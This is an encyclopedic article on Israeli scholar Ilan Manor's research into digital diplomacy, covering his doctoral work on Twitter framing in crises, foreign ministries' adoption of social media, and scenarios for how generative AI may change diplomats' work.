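# Ilan Manor: Research on Digital Diplomacy and Generative AI

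## Ilan Manor's career and the study of digital diplomacy

Ilan Manor is an Israeli scholar of digital diplomacy, the use of digital technologies by diplomats and foreign ministries to pursue foreign policy goals. He teaches communication studies at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. His best-known work is *The Digitalization of Public Diplomacy*, a 2019 book on how digital technologies change diplomats' norms and working habits. Since 2023 he has written more and more about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request.

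Manor's research on chatbots is closely related to his earlier research on social media. Most of his work concerns public diplomacy, a state's communication with foreign publics in support of its foreign policy. Diplomats use it to try to influence how people abroad understand an event or what they think of the diplomats' country. Manor has also studied the related practice of nation branding, the organised effort to shape a country's image and reputation abroad, and his early studies of it on social media used the term "selfie diplomacy". For about a decade, social media were the obvious place for both activities. Today someone who wonders why the United States supports Ukraine, or whether a country is safe to visit, can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that companies train on large amounts of text, and foreign ministries do not control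 their answers.

Manor took up the subject in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, in the opinion piece "ChatGPT and the Threat to Diplomacy". According to his *Author profile* on E-IR, the international relations website that ran the piece, he urged diplomats to experiment with chatbots, identify the risks and then work with AI companies to reduce them.

### How the field began

Diplomats had adapted to new media before. In *Lessons from the Evolution of Digital Diplomacy*, Manor (2016) partly credited radio with the rise of public diplomacy. In his doctoral thesis, *Digital Diplomacy in Times of Upheaval*, Manor (2019) gave several reasons why social media were harder to deal with. Audiences had scattered, so a diplomat could no longer reach a large part of a population by appearing on CNN or writing for a London newspaper. Bloggers and citizen journalists were publishing their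 own accounts of events, which often conflicted with those of governments, and established news organisations were picking them up. During the Arab Spring, citizen journalists portrayed events as democratic revolts, while Arab media channels portrayed them as dangerous riots. News organisations had also begun to report events online as they happened, which left ministries little time to prepare a response.

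Ministries joined social media platforms to compete. The US State Department first went online specifically to counter al-Qaeda's messages there. By the time Manor finished his thesis, an estimated 90% of UN member states had some presence on social media.

Research on digital diplomacy took off around 2012, and Manor was working in the field nearly from the start. In a 2022 interview with the communication scholar Zhao Alexandre Huang, published as Manor and Huang's *Digitalization of public diplomacy*, he described the mood of those years as "cyber optimism". An American diplomat told him with some excitement about the "virtual embassy" to Iran, a website meant to stand in for the embassy the United States lacks there. Americans would use it to learn what Iranians thought of the United States, and perhaps to change their minds. By Manor's account, hopes for dialogue faded from 2014 as ministries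 focused on managing the flow of information and promoting national narratives.

### From Tel Aviv to Oxford

Manor studied psychology and communications at Tel Aviv University and stayed there for a master's degree, according to his short self-portrait for Ben-Gurion University's *Department of Communication Studies*. He got his research subject from his father, who was a diplomat for 43 years. Manor told Huang that his father came home angry one day because the foreign ministry now wanted him on social media, on top of all the emails and memos. Manor was looking for a thesis topic and was fascinated by the question of why diplomats needed to be on social media, which also suited a student of communication.

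He pursued the question at Oxford, where he wrote a doctorate in international development at St Cross College under Corneliu Bjola, a scholar of diplomacy. The thesis dates from 2019, and he probably received the degree in 2020, though sources disagree. The title page is dated Trinity Term 2019, Oxford's summer term. Oxford's archive record for *Digital diplomacy in times of upheaval* (2020) gives a deposit date of 11 November 2020, and the author note on Abbey's page for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* says he received the doctorate in 2020. The Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust, which runs his Oxford scholarship, dates the degree to 2018 in its profile *Ilan Manor*. He cannot have finished by then, because in early 2019 an episode of The #DigitalDiplomacy Podcast, also titled *Ilan Manor* and produced by the Danish embassy in Spain, still introduced him as a doctoral candidate.

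### The doctoral thesis

Manor wanted to know how foreign ministries use digital tools during crises, and whether outsiders could learn from this how to manage a crisis. He drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people make sense of a situation through basic schemes of interpretation, or "primary frameworks". Manor reasoned that a ministry in a crisis will use Twitter to give the public such a framework almost as fast as events unfold, and that ministries on opposite sides will offer different ones. He called the gap between their frameworks "frame distance", and argued that a wider gap means greater disagreement between the governments and a greater chance of escalation, while the chance of de-escalation grows as the gap narrows.

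He tested the idea on 2,012 tweets from two crises of 2014. The American and Russian foreign ministries posted one set during the Crimean crisis, and the Israeli foreign ministry and the Hamas government posted the other during that summer's war in Gaza. He identified the frameworks each side used, described them along four dimensions and ranked tweets on a sentiment scale. He then calculated weekly distance scores, covering eleven weeks for Crimea and eight for Gaza, where the scores begin only in the third week. He also ran the Gaza scores again in three-day clusters. He wanted to find what he called pressure points, the moments when mediation may be most warranted or most effective. If the gap widened, for instance, mediators would know to step in and contain the crisis before it got worse.

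Manor reports in his abstract that ministries used Twitter to frame events in real time, and that he could identify pressure points from the distance between their frames.

The first finding is easy to accept, but the second is more ambitious and the evidence for it is thinner. Manor measured both crises years after they happened, and no mediator acted on the scores. Such a test can show at most that frame distance rises and falls with events on the ground. Only use in a live crisis could show whether a diplomat who intervened at a pressure point would have done any better. Manor himself raises another difficulty in his opening chapter. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam, he points out that leaders bargain abroad and at home simultaneously, and may misstate their position to one audience for the sake of the other. If so, a fierce week on Twitter might reflect a government's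 trouble with its own voters while its diplomats quietly move towards a deal, and frame distance would rise even as the real disagreement narrowed.

### The Oxford group and the advisory work

While writing his thesis, Manor helped found the Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group, which the University of Southern California's Center on Public Diplomacy dates to 2016. Bjola led the group with two of his doctoral students, Manor and Jennifer Cassidy. It brought together scholars and practitioners from the beginning. *Practicing Digital Diaspora Diplomacy* (Bjola, 2016) describes a May 2016 seminar on how embassies deal with their citizens and kin abroad, which representatives of the Ethiopian foreign ministry and 20 embassies in London attended.

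The group's events grew larger. The Oxford Department of International Development's *Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group* page lists a workshop at the UN in Geneva, a series of ambassadors' forums in London co-hosted with embassies, and a December 2017 conference in Jerusalem, held with the Israeli foreign ministry, that drew diplomats from more than 20 ministries. In 2019, the group presented a study in Berlin, commissioned by the German foreign ministry, of how selected foreign services handle digital diplomacy and strategic communication. Artificial intelligence was already a topic. A London forum in November 2017 covered big data and algorithms, and *Advising on the use of digital diplomacy*, the department's account of the group's work, published around 2018, lists AI among the group's research topics, along with virtual reality and blockchain.

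Biographical notes on Manor also credit him with consulting work between 2016 and 2020. They usually list eight foreign ministries as clients (American, British, Danish, Estonian, German, Greek, Israeli and Swedish), along with UN bodies in Geneva and New York. That list comes from Manor's own blog, *Exploring Digital Diplomacy*, which he has kept since the mid-2010s. The post usually cited dates from December 2016, before most of the work it is supposed to document.

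Oxford's pages support part of the blog's list. According to the Oxford department, the group ran workshops with the German and Israeli ministries and held events at the UN in two cities, and the British Foreign Office asked it to contribute to an online course. Sweden's embassy in London co-hosted one of the forums, but co-hosting a forum is not the same as hiring a consultant. The pages do not list the Danish, American, Greek or Estonian ministries as clients. They do list the Dutch and Lithuanian ministries, which are missing from the blog's list, as partners. The department was describing its own researchers, and it credited the group as a whole. Manor clearly advised foreign ministries, but his own account is the only evidence for several of those he names.

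This kind of access is important to research on diplomats. Manor told Huang that ambassadors to the UN coordinate votes in WhatsApp groups and that embassies use software to gauge the mood of the comments they receive. Such practices are much harder to learn about from outside than a ministry's tweets, which anyone can collect. Practitioners can also explain why an account looks the way it does, including who approves a post or what a ministry is afraid of. Some practitioners use the results of the research too. Lithuania's foreign ministry drew on its exchanges with the Oxford group when it began to write recommendations for embassies on using social media during a crisis or a terrorist attack.

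Working with foreign ministries makes researchers somewhat less independent of them. The Oxford researchers were advising officials on how to "optimise" their digital diplomacy, and a scholar who has given such advice may later have to judge practices he helped to shape. The ministries that invite academics in are also likely to be more enthusiastic and open than others, so research that relies on their cooperation may make the profession look better than it is. Scholars who depend on these invitations also have a reason to soften their criticism.

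Among the cases Manor studies, his ties to Israel are the closest. Its foreign ministry employed his father and was a partner in the Jerusalem conference. Israel is also one of the four actors in the thesis. The Oxford Department of International Development's *New article co-authored by Ilan Manor explores social media framing* announced a separate article by Manor and Rhys Crilley on how the ministry framed the 2014 war on social media. Manor discloses the family connection in the thesis acknowledgements, where he thanks his father for introductions to foreign diplomats and visits to ministries, and says that these experiences shaped his understanding of the field. The thesis also uses public tweets, which a sceptical reader could collect and code again.

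Manor also criticises governments. He told Huang that the official use of memes by Ukraine, which is not on the list of clients, was "a huge mistake" because it turned the war into a contest of good against evil and would leave audiences disillusioned with any negotiated peace.

### Posts and books since 2019

Manor was a research fellow at the USC Center on Public Diplomacy from 2019 to 2021, according to its *Ilan Manor* page, and he still writes for its website. In 2021 he received a postdoctoral fellowship from the Azrieli Foundation and returned to Tel Aviv University to work in its Dan School of Communication. Ben-Gurion University appointed him in 2022. He is a senior lecturer there, according to the university's staff page, *Dr. Ilan Manor*, though some encyclopedia entries call him a professor. Since 2025 he has also been an editor of *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy*, a journal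 on the two subjects he has worked on longest.

Three books mark the period:

- *The Digitalization of Public Diplomacy* (2019) is his own account of how digital technologies alter the norms, values and routines of diplomats.
- *Public Diplomacy and the Politics of Uncertainty* (2021), which he co-edited, is about the ways digital technologies unsettle political systems and make diplomacy less predictable.
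- *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* (2024), edited with Bjola, is a reference work by many authors on the field as a whole.

Before his 2019 book, which is sometimes taken for his first, Manor published a shorter monograph, *Are We There Yet* (2016), with the Dutch publisher Brill. It analysed the digital activities of the Israeli, Polish, Finnish and Norwegian ministries, according to Young Diplomats' *Ilan Manor, Digital Diplomacy Scholar at the University of Oxford*.

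Manor's attention was shifting to AI just as the handbook came out. In their *Introduction*, Bjola and Manor describe technological disruption as both destructive and creative, opening new opportunities while provoking resistance from people whose ways of working it upsets. Much of what Manor has published since applies that concern to AI. The first ten works on his Ben-Gurion University research profile are from 2025 and 2026, and four have AI in the title. His recent essays for the USC center include one on how an AI system's country of origin matters and another on AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) as a channel for disinformation.

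## How foreign ministries take up digital technology

Before he turned to AI, Manor was known mainly for the idea of the "digitalization of diplomacy", a long process in which digital technologies change how diplomats and their institutions think and work. He set out the idea in a 2018 working paper for the Oxford group and developed it in his 2019 book.

### Why Manor wanted a new term

In *The Digitalization of Diplomacy*, Manor (2018) listed many names for the field, including "net diplomacy", "cyber diplomacy", "Twiplomacy" and "public diplomacy 2.0". He thought most of them were too narrow and "digital diplomacy" was too broad. Scholars redefined "digital diplomacy" for each new study, and Manor had done so himself. In 2015 he used it to mean a state's use of social media to pursue foreign policy and manage its image, and in 2016 he used it to mean the overall effect of information technology,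 including email, on diplomacy.

He objected mainly that such labels divide ministries into digital and non-digital ones, when no ministry becomes digital on the day it opens a Twitter account. In *The Digitalization of Public Diplomacy*, Manor (2019) adds that digital diplomacy, unlike bilateral and multilateral diplomacy, is not a separate branch of the profession. For example, a press attaché who sends a journalist a direct message on Twitter is still doing press work.

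The book describes digitalization as a gradual change in diplomats' values and routines, in how their institutions are organised, and in the metaphors they use to understand their work. Manor's best example is the US State Department's Digital Outreach Team. After President Obama's speech in Cairo in June 2009, the team visited popular Arab websites to talk with their users. The team took more than two days to answer a comment, because members researched every reply and then approved it together in a meeting. By then the conversation had usually moved on. Answering faster required letting diplomats post on their own judgment, so the department began to train them and sent guidebooks to its embassies.

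Ministries also adapted the technology to their own habits. By 2013 many preferred question-and-answer sessions on Twitter, which lasted a fixed time and let diplomats choose which questions to take. Manor calls this "quarantined" engagement.

The working paper sorts such changes into a grid. Its rows are the audiences, institutions, practitioners and practice of diplomacy, and its columns are norms, behaviour, procedures and concepts. Manor fills it in for one example, the spread of social media and its effect on how embassies help citizens abroad:

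| | Norms and beliefs | Behaviour | Procedures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences | People should be connected | Keeping several social media accounts | Looking for news and analysis online | The online world extends the offline one |
| Institutions | The ministry is a service provider | Giving consular help over social media | Guidelines for embassies in a crisis | Domestic diplomacy |
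| Practitioners | Diplomats give up some control over communication | Selecting information for followers in real time | Crowdsourcing consular help | Power moves from ministry to embassy |
| Practice | Speed and timing matter more than accuracy | Sharing information instead of keeping it | Identifying reliable sources | Real-time diplomacy |

### How social habits reach the ministry

Manor argues that much of this change starts outside the ministry. Social media companies make money from data about their users, so their platforms reward people who share a lot and develop a recognisable persona. Users come to value openness and authenticity. Diplomats are users too, and they bring these values to work. Their ministries have their own reason to adopt them, because they compete for attention with everyone else online.

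This helps Manor explain behaviour that looks foolish by traditional standards. When the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian diplomats over alleged interference in the 2016 election, Russia's embassy in London tweeted a picture of a duckling with the word "lame" across it. Manor accepts that the tweet neither changed British policy nor won over the British public, but it fit the abrasive persona the embassy had built and appeared in news articles in ten countries.

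Ministries take up digital technology at different speeds and in different directions. Manor thinks the pace depends on factors such as the number of embassies a ministry runs, the age of its diplomats, and whether a career diplomat or a public relations specialist heads the digital department. National goals also matter. New Zealand's ministry wanted to monitor online conversations for early signs of upheaval abroad, while Poland's used YouTube to distance the country from Nazi atrocities. The book's last chapter, *A Discussion of the Digitalization of Public Diplomacy*, also cites governments' domestic agendas and innovative foreign ministers.

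A ministry can also pull back from digital technology. Under Carl Bildt, a foreign minister who blogged and championed digital tools, Sweden opened an embassy in the virtual world Second Life in 2007. Few people came to most of its events, and it closed in 2012. After Bildt left office, the ministry became more cautious online, and practitioners began to call this kind of reversal the "Carl Bildt Effect".

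### From targeting to tailoring

Manor divides the history of digitalization into two stages. In the first, from 2007 to 2014, ministries opened social media accounts in large numbers and used them much like radio, posting messages and assuming the public would receive them. The second began with the Crimean crisis, when Russia flooded platforms with false stories and Western ministries struggled to reach Ukrainians who did not already follow them.

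Manor most stresses the move from "targeting" to "tailoring". A targeted message suits a large and varied audience. His example is "don't drink and drive", which applies to every driver. A tailored campaign might address only 18-year-old drivers. Its designers would first find out what 18-year-olds believe about alcohol and whether they would rather take a bus home or ride with a sober friend, then write and test messages based on the answers. Early digital diplomacy was far from tailored. Manor cites a study he wrote with Ronit Kampf and Elad Segev, which found that 11 ministries had also published 85% of their Facebook content on Twitter.

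Algorithms gave ministries another reason to change. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, Canada's foreign ministry realised that Twitter would show its messages mainly to people who already followed it or took an interest in such matters, and most Canadians stranded in Nepal did neither. To reach them, the ministry added a trending hashtag to its tweets and asked followers to share them.

India's foreign ministry went furthest in tailoring its communication, with a smartphone app that lets users choose which subjects to follow. A journalist can track press briefings and state visits, and a tourist can track a visa application. People had downloaded the app more than 100,000 times when Manor wrote. He does not take tailoring as a sign that ministries have come to value dialogue, since a tailored message may simply persuade better.

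The general trend is plausible, but the two stages are less distinct than Manor suggests. His "classic example" of a first-stage tactic is the duckling tweet, which Russia's embassy posted at the end of 2016, more than two years after the first stage supposedly ended. He could answer that the embassy changed its tactics at its own pace, but he says the second stage began with the Russian government's own conduct in Crimea. India's app also has no obvious connection with Crimea. Platforms' restrictions on the free reach of posts would have pushed ministries towards tailoring even without a war.

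### A Palestinian page for Israelis

One of the book's fullest country cases is "Palestine in Hebrew", a Facebook page that a committee of the Palestine Liberation Organization launched in November 2015. Palestine has no diplomatic mission in Israel, and Israeli media rarely interview Palestinian officials. Building on his earlier work with the political scientist Marcus Holmes, Manor treats the page as a virtual embassy that makes up for both gaps.

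He analysed the 54 posts the page published between January and May 2017. He expected the page to be especially active then because the Trump administration was trying to bring about direct negotiations. He sorted the posts into nine themes. The most common was the values of a future Palestinian state, with posts about women's role in society, the national orchestra and nonviolent resistance. The second was a better future for both peoples, which included a Passover greeting to Israelis. The third was Israelis and prominent Jews, including Albert Einstein, who supported Palestinian statehood or peace. Far fewer posts denounced the occupation, and posts showing violence by Israeli soldiers were among the rarest.

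Manor reads this as a message aimed at Israelis, many of whom see their country as the region's only democracy and worry about what they would lose if Palestine became independent. He also notes what the page left out, including payments to the families of convicted terrorists and how a Palestinian government would stay free of Hamas's influence.

He found that the average post drew 47 likes, 4 shares and 15 comments, but the comments tended to be extremely hostile, with profanity, racial stereotypes and calls to violence. The page replied to comments 66 times in January, 13 times each in March and May, and not at all in February or April.

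Manor concludes that the Palestinian committee's Facebook page seems to "succeed where others have failed". Israel's virtual embassy to six Gulf states, a Twitter account launched in 2013, went nearly silent within three months, and the American virtual embassy to Iran mostly broadcast messages. He suggests that the page did better because Facebook suits relationships better than Twitter, the committee's purpose was to engage with Israelis, and Palestinian officials live close to the people they were writing to.

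Manor's figures show far less interaction than the continuous conversation he describes. At 15 comments a post, the page received about 800 comments in five months and answered 92, or about one in nine. More than two-thirds of those answers came in January. This is a better record than that of Israel's account. The posts also reveal little about digitalization as he defines it, since they show what the committee wanted Israelis to read but not who approved it or whether the work changed how Palestinian officials thought about their jobs. Manor still shows that a government without an embassy can address a hostile public cheaply and in that public's own language.

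### Evidence from diplomats themselves

In *Digital Nativity and Digital Diplomacy*, Manor and Kampf (2022) asked 133 diplomats from six foreign ministries about their values to find out whether those values are changing. They compared "digital natives", who grew up with digital technology, with older "digital immigrants". In his book, Manor had followed the writer Marc Prensky in using 1980 as the dividing birth year, and had described immigrants as people who need time and effort to master new tools.

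The survey only partly confirmed this. Manor and Kampf found few differences in how well the two groups could operate the technology, but substantial differences in what they thought it was for. Digital immigrants used social networks to send out messages and gain influence, and were less likely to interact with followers or value their feedback. Manor and Kampf warn that ministries may therefore lose feedback that could help them make policy.

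This survey is some of the most direct evidence for Manor's theory because it concerns beliefs rather than posts. But it also complicates the theory, because if younger diplomats value feedback and older ones do not, a ministry may change mainly because people retire, without anyone changing their mind. A survey taken at one moment also cannot separate the effect of generation from that of age or rank. Senior diplomats may care less about Facebook comments because they have other work to do, and today's digital natives may care less too once they are ambassadors.

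Diplomats use WhatsApp out of public view. Cornut, Manor and Blumenthal (2022), in *WhatsApp with Diplomatic Practices in Geneva?*, describe how diplomats at embassies and permanent missions increasingly use the app to communicate with their peers, and use WhatsApp groups to coordinate initiatives in multilateral forums. A paper published by UNITAR, the UN's training institute, also reports that diplomats were already using the app in international negotiations before the pandemic.

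The practice fits a prediction in Manor's working paper that an ambassador who uses WhatsApp with family may soon use it with colleagues. But diplomats may have joined these groups simply because they were fast and free and everyone else was already in them. Manor's explanation would be stronger if the heaviest private users were also the first to use the app at work.

In *Public Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Bjola, Cassidy and Manor offer an account that depends less on social values. They expect ministries to accept a technology when diplomats think it makes their work more effective, and to resist it when diplomats associate it with disinformation and propaganda. Some of the essay's forecasts have proved wrong, including an estimate it repeats that holographic meetings would replace applications like Skype by 2025. Its warning that fabricated videos of leaders could disrupt negotiations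 has held up much better. The pandemic soon forced ministries to work remotely whatever they thought of the tools, and Bjola and Manor went on to study "hybrid diplomacy", the resulting mix of physical and virtual meetings.

### What posts can show about audiences

Much of Manor's other evidence comes from what ministries publish. In *Visually framing the Gaza War of 2014*, Manor and Crilley (2018) examined the Israeli foreign ministry's tweets during that summer's war, including the images, which earlier research on digital diplomacy had largely neglected. According to the Oxford Department of International Development, they identified three recurring visual themes and 14 frames in the ministry's language, all of which served to legitimise Israel's policies. The images connected the written frames, which dealt with the present, to a longer national story by referring to the past to explain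 the war and what might follow it.

Related research on the same ministry, *The Mediatisation of Ministries of Foreign Affairs* (2022), found statistically that images increased engagement with the ministry's tweets. This is limited evidence about audiences, because engagement includes furious replies as well as supportive ones. The comments on the Palestinian page show how far engagement can differ from agreement. Neither study shows that anyone changed their mind about the war.

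Manor is often careful about what digital campaigns can achieve. He writes that infographics alone will not change people's behaviour, and he criticises a State Department Twitter channel that tried to turn people away from the Islamic State. He is less careful about the Obama administration's Twitter campaign for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He presents the campaign as a model of digital strategy because it had a measurable goal, ratification by Congress. Congress never ratified the agreement, which survived because Senate Democrats blocked a resolution of disapproval. The campaign's effect on that vote is hard to separate from the effect of weeks of ordinary lobbying.

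### Can the framework be tested?

At least two journals reviewed *The Digitalization of Public Diplomacy*, with reviews by Eggeling (2019) in the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* and Gerardo Diaz Bartolome (2022) in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy*. Diaz Bartolome praised the book's timeliness and new conceptual framework, and called it "a key reference work" for people who want to make full use of digital tools. Bruce Gregory, who compiles a long-running list of resources on public diplomacy, praised its evidence and its "flair" in 2019. The publisher quotes both Diaz Bartolome and Gregory on its page for the book, but publishers choose favorable comments for such pages.

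*Exploring China's Digitalization of Public Diplomacy on Weibo and Twitter* (Huang and Wang, 2021) applies similar ideas to China, comparing what its foreign ministry posted at home and abroad during the trade war with the United States. The study found that the ministry was active online but kept tight central control over its messages. It emphasised advocacy and narrative, and ignored listening and exchange. The ministry seems to have adopted digital tools without the openness that digital habits might be expected to bring.

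In his doctoral dissertation at Corvinus University of Budapest, Goromboly raises a similar doubt about transparency. He finds that digital platforms have opened diplomacy to more public scrutiny, but less evenly on contested, high-impact issues, and that the new accountability may have no measurable consequences. He also disagrees with Manor's view that the change is a process of slow trial and error, and sees it as a "paradigmatic shift".

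Manor could reply that China is going through its own process, but that reply would expose the main weakness of his framework. Ministries can move at any speed and in any direction, so almost any behaviour fits. Even a ministry that only broadcasts fits, because it can be classed as being at an earlier stage than one that talks with the public. His own research mostly found broadcasting, with little two-way conversation in 500 Facebook posts by five African ministries and 280 by four Lithuanian embassies. He still concludes that diplomats "may be on a trajectory toward greater dialogue and engagement".

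The grid does not settle the matter either, because it classifies changes without measuring them. Its categories also overlap. In another of the working paper's examples, all four entries under "concepts" are versions of the idea of a network. Manor himself still used the older term in 2024, when he and Bjola edited a handbook with "digital diplomacy" in its title.

Manor partly answers such doubts in his 2022 interview with Huang, where they discuss transparency as the core of social media. He argues that diplomacy has had to become more open because people online now scrutinise negotiations that once took place in secret. But in his book he describes how some ministries turned from building relationships back to seeking influence after the Crimean crisis. The two statements are compatible if the public's expectations have changed more than ministries' conduct has. This claim is narrower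 than the book's main one, and the Chinese case does not contradict it.

Researchers could test the larger claim by following the same ministries for several years. They could record how long each ministry takes to answer a question and how many officials must approve a post. They could also repeat the survey of diplomats to see whether individuals change their views or are replaced by younger colleagues with different ones. A ministry that used these tools heavily for a decade with no change in its routines or its diplomats' beliefs would count against Manor's theory.

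## What generative AI may do to the work of diplomats

In early 2023, most public worry about ChatGPT concerned exams, student essays and legal petitions. Manor thought diplomacy deserved the same attention. In his April 2023 essay for E-International Relations, *ChatGPT and the Threat to Diplomacy*, he described some ways the chatbot could help diplomats. An ambassador could get a quick draft of a UN address, and a Western diplomat about to meet Russian counterparts could ask for a summary of everything Russia had said about the future of the Donbas.

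The threats Manor described came mostly from the public's use of the chatbot. People would ask it about world events, and some of the answers would be false. A user might read that Russia never bombed Syria, or that George Soros engineered Covid-19. Manor expected people to grow estranged and resentful as such answers drifted further from reality, which would help populist leaders who despise diplomacy. He also worried about forged history. ChatGPT would not produce a transcript of Churchill and Roosevelt discussing whether to bomb the concentration camps, but it would write a fictional account of that conversation. His remaining concern was how chatbots describe particular countries, which later became a separate research subject.

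Manor wanted diplomats to raise these risks with AI companies before chatbots became as hard to reform as social media. In a companion post, *The AI Moves In* (dated 2024 but apparently from early 2023), he called for regulation that would make chatbots cite their sources and label answers that might be biased or inaccurate.

The weak part of the essay is its argument that wrong chatbot answers lead, through many steps, to populist governments. Manor offers no evidence that these errors leave people estranged, and estrangement could have many other causes. His advice to diplomats is sound without this argument, because a false answer about a country's policy is a problem for that country's embassy whether or not it affects elections.

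### How far and how deep

In 2024 Bjola and Manor distinguished two ways in which a technology can speed up change in diplomacy. Horizontal acceleration is the number of areas of diplomacy it reaches, and vertical acceleration is how deeply it affects them. If every department of a ministry drafts its memos with a chatbot, for instance, the change is mostly horizontal. It is mostly vertical if the ministry uses AI only for lost passports but lets it handle each case from start to finish.

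Bjola and Manor name their three scenarios after figures from Greek myth. In the Dedalus scenario, AI reaches only a few areas and mainly affects diplomats' daily routines. In the Heracles scenario, AI affects many areas deeply. Governments' AI systems deal with one another and human diplomats become mere messengers, which Bjola and Manor call "the end of diplomacy". They expect many ministries to end up in the Pygmalion scenario, which falls between these two.

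The two measures are more useful than the scenarios, because the Pygmalion scenario groups together ministries with different needs. Dedalus is low on both measures and Heracles is high on both, so Pygmalion has to cover every mixed case. A ministry where use is wide but shallow probably needs to train all its staff, while one where use is narrow but deep needs to watch a single department closely.

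The article appeared in a special issue of *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy* that included much more sceptical pieces. In *Yet another turn*, Sevin and Eken (2024) point out that scholars of international relations keep announcing "turns" that change little. Second Life, for example, once inspired a research agenda, and every embassy there has since closed. They accept that AI will matter far more, but they object to asking how diplomacy should adapt to AI, because that question puts the tool first. They would start with what diplomats find hard and then see whether AI helps.

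They consider trust the hardest problem. They contrast the trust built in the water negotiations of the 1990s, in which Jordan and Israel moved from conflict to cooperation, with trust in research on AI that plays the board game *Diplomacy*, where a player earns it mainly by not breaking promises. They fear that scholars who begin with AI will study the parts of diplomacy that involve data and neglect the rest. They note that states depend on commercial platforms whose owners have their own interests.

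This is a good argument against the Heracles scenario. Two AI systems could exchange draft treaties without giving either government a reason to believe the other will comply. But a researcher who starts only from diplomats' needs will miss changes that no diplomat asked for, such as the public beginning to ask chatbots about foreign policy, which Manor had noticed in 2023.

### Dull speeches and in-house tools

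In *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, Manor (2025) reports what some ministries had learned from trying the tools. He writes that diplomats were mostly interested in automating routine work, partly because newspapers kept predicting that AI would automate everyone's routine work. Some had found the results formulaic. A diplomat who read an AI-generated speech to the UN Human Rights Council said that "no one would remember this address five minutes after it was given".

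*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) quotes Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT's talking points with the ones his department had written for him and found them "close enough to be scary". That may be a low bar, because many official speeches are meant to be forgettable and lose little if the draft is formulaic.

Diplomats had higher hopes for in-house systems that could analyse a ministry's own emails, reports and records of negotiations. Bjola and Manor had named this kind of work "digital diplomatic intelligence", which their article *First contact* (2025) defines as the use of big data and digital analysis to reduce geopolitical uncertainty and guide decisions in time. In an overview of the special issue for the website The Place Brand Observer, Rauhut Kompaniets lists Bjola and Manor's three conditions for it: good data, well-designed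 algorithms and ethical collaboration.

In his 2025 post, Manor added the more basic doubt that such tools depend on the assumption that "the future will mirror the past", while crises often differ from earlier ones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine did not look like its stealthy annexation of Crimea, and Covid-19 did not behave like Ebola.

### Lessons from 90 studies

A 2026 review article builds a larger argument around this doubt, drawing heavily on Manor's research. It reviews 90 studies of digital diplomacy from 2012 to 2025 to identify what shaped ministries' use of earlier technologies, on the theory that similar factors will shape their use of AI. This continues the approach of Manor's digitalization framework, in which social habits and institutions matter as much as the tools.

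The article promises six factors but sets out five, unless one counts metaphors and media coverage separately.

| Factor | Effect on earlier technologies | What it may mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors and media coverage | Diplomats engaged with users when social media were "town squares" and grew wary when they became "echo chambers" | Talk of machines that "reason" makes officials more likely to trust them |
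| Economic logic | Platforms rewarded sharing and attention, so diplomats live-tweeted summits and made jokes | AI rewards collecting data and automating work |
| Use by ordinary people | Diplomats followed the public to blogs, virtual worlds and social media | Ministries may build chatbots that form emotional ties with foreign users |
| Government policy | Canada's government limited what its diplomats could post | Governments that see AI as a security matter may allow only simple uses |
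| The ministry's own culture | Cautious ministries feared a public backlash | Ministries that tolerate risk will experiment more |

Different mixes of these factors lead to three scenarios. In the first, "De-evolution", diplomats turn from experts into "data gatherers". AI systems need a constant supply of fresh information, and automating routine work frees diplomats to provide it. Social media set a precedent by turning many diplomats into producers of daily content.

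In the "Augmentation" scenario, a ministry builds its own system, a "StateGPT", to search its archives, compare drafts of agreements and track leaders' statements for signs of escalation or compromise. Diplomats still mediate. According to the article, this scenario is most likely in ministries that tolerate risk and value diplomats' skill at interpreting events and building trust. The need for augmentation is greatest when crises overlap, as in the Gaza war, which also drew in Iran, Hezbollah and armed groups in Yemen, Iraq and Syria.

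In the third scenario, "Virtuality", diplomats who are far apart use virtual reality to meet in a simulated room or visit a melting glacier together, while AI takes notes and translates. The idea is based on research in which diplomats tended to keep technologies that brought them closer to colleagues and only partly accept those that made closeness harder, such as Zoom. Virtuality might appeal to small states that cannot afford many embassies.

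Virtuality is the least convincing of the three. Headsets cover the eyes, so software has to reconstruct the eye contact that is supposed to build trust. The article cites Barbados, the first country with an embassy in the Metaverse, as a sign that small states will adopt such tools, but Sevin and Eken had already described the Metaverse embassies as unused.

The article acknowledges that the underlying evidence also has a gap. Scholars have mostly studied technologies that diplomats adopted and know little about the ones they turned down. For example, even if an enthusiastic minister was behind every virtual embassy, that would show little about whether enthusiasm leads to adoption unless scholars also counted the enthusiastic ministers whose ministries never opened one.

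### A conflict forecast, worked through

The article's main warnings about using AI in policymaking are two "paradoxes." The temporal paradox is Manor's 2025 objection that a system trained on past crises prepares diplomats for the past. The uncertainty paradox is that AI seems to make policy more certain, but its biases make the results less predictable.

Slunkin describes PREVIEW, an early-warning system built by Germany's foreign ministry. Every quarter, it combined public data on armed conflict, terrorism and the economy with satellite images of night-time lights, and scored each country on the likelihood of violent escalation within a year. Officials used the list of the ten highest-scoring countries to decide where to send preventive diplomacy and money.

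The five factors explain only part of this. The metaphor of "early warning" may encourage too much trust, since a radar detects a missile already in flight, while PREVIEW estimated the odds of conflict. The system needed constant data, but outside organisations supplied much of it, so German diplomats did not have to gather it themselves. Public habits hardly apply, because few people forecast wars in their private lives. Government policy clearly mattered, because the scores were tied to spending. Even a cautious ministry can accept an internal dashboard, because its mistakes do not spread online.

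The temporal paradox applies to PREVIEW less than one might expect. The system used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from past cases and combines their results. One tree might split cases by whether incomes fell and then by whether violence had already risen nearby. The method relies on the warning signs keeping roughly the same meaning, but it can give a country a high score for a combination of signs that no country has shown before.

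The paradox does apply when the causes change or are missing from the data. Data on night-time lights contain little information about one leader's private decision to invade. A random forest that predicts conflict intensity also averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a war worse than the worst one in its training data.

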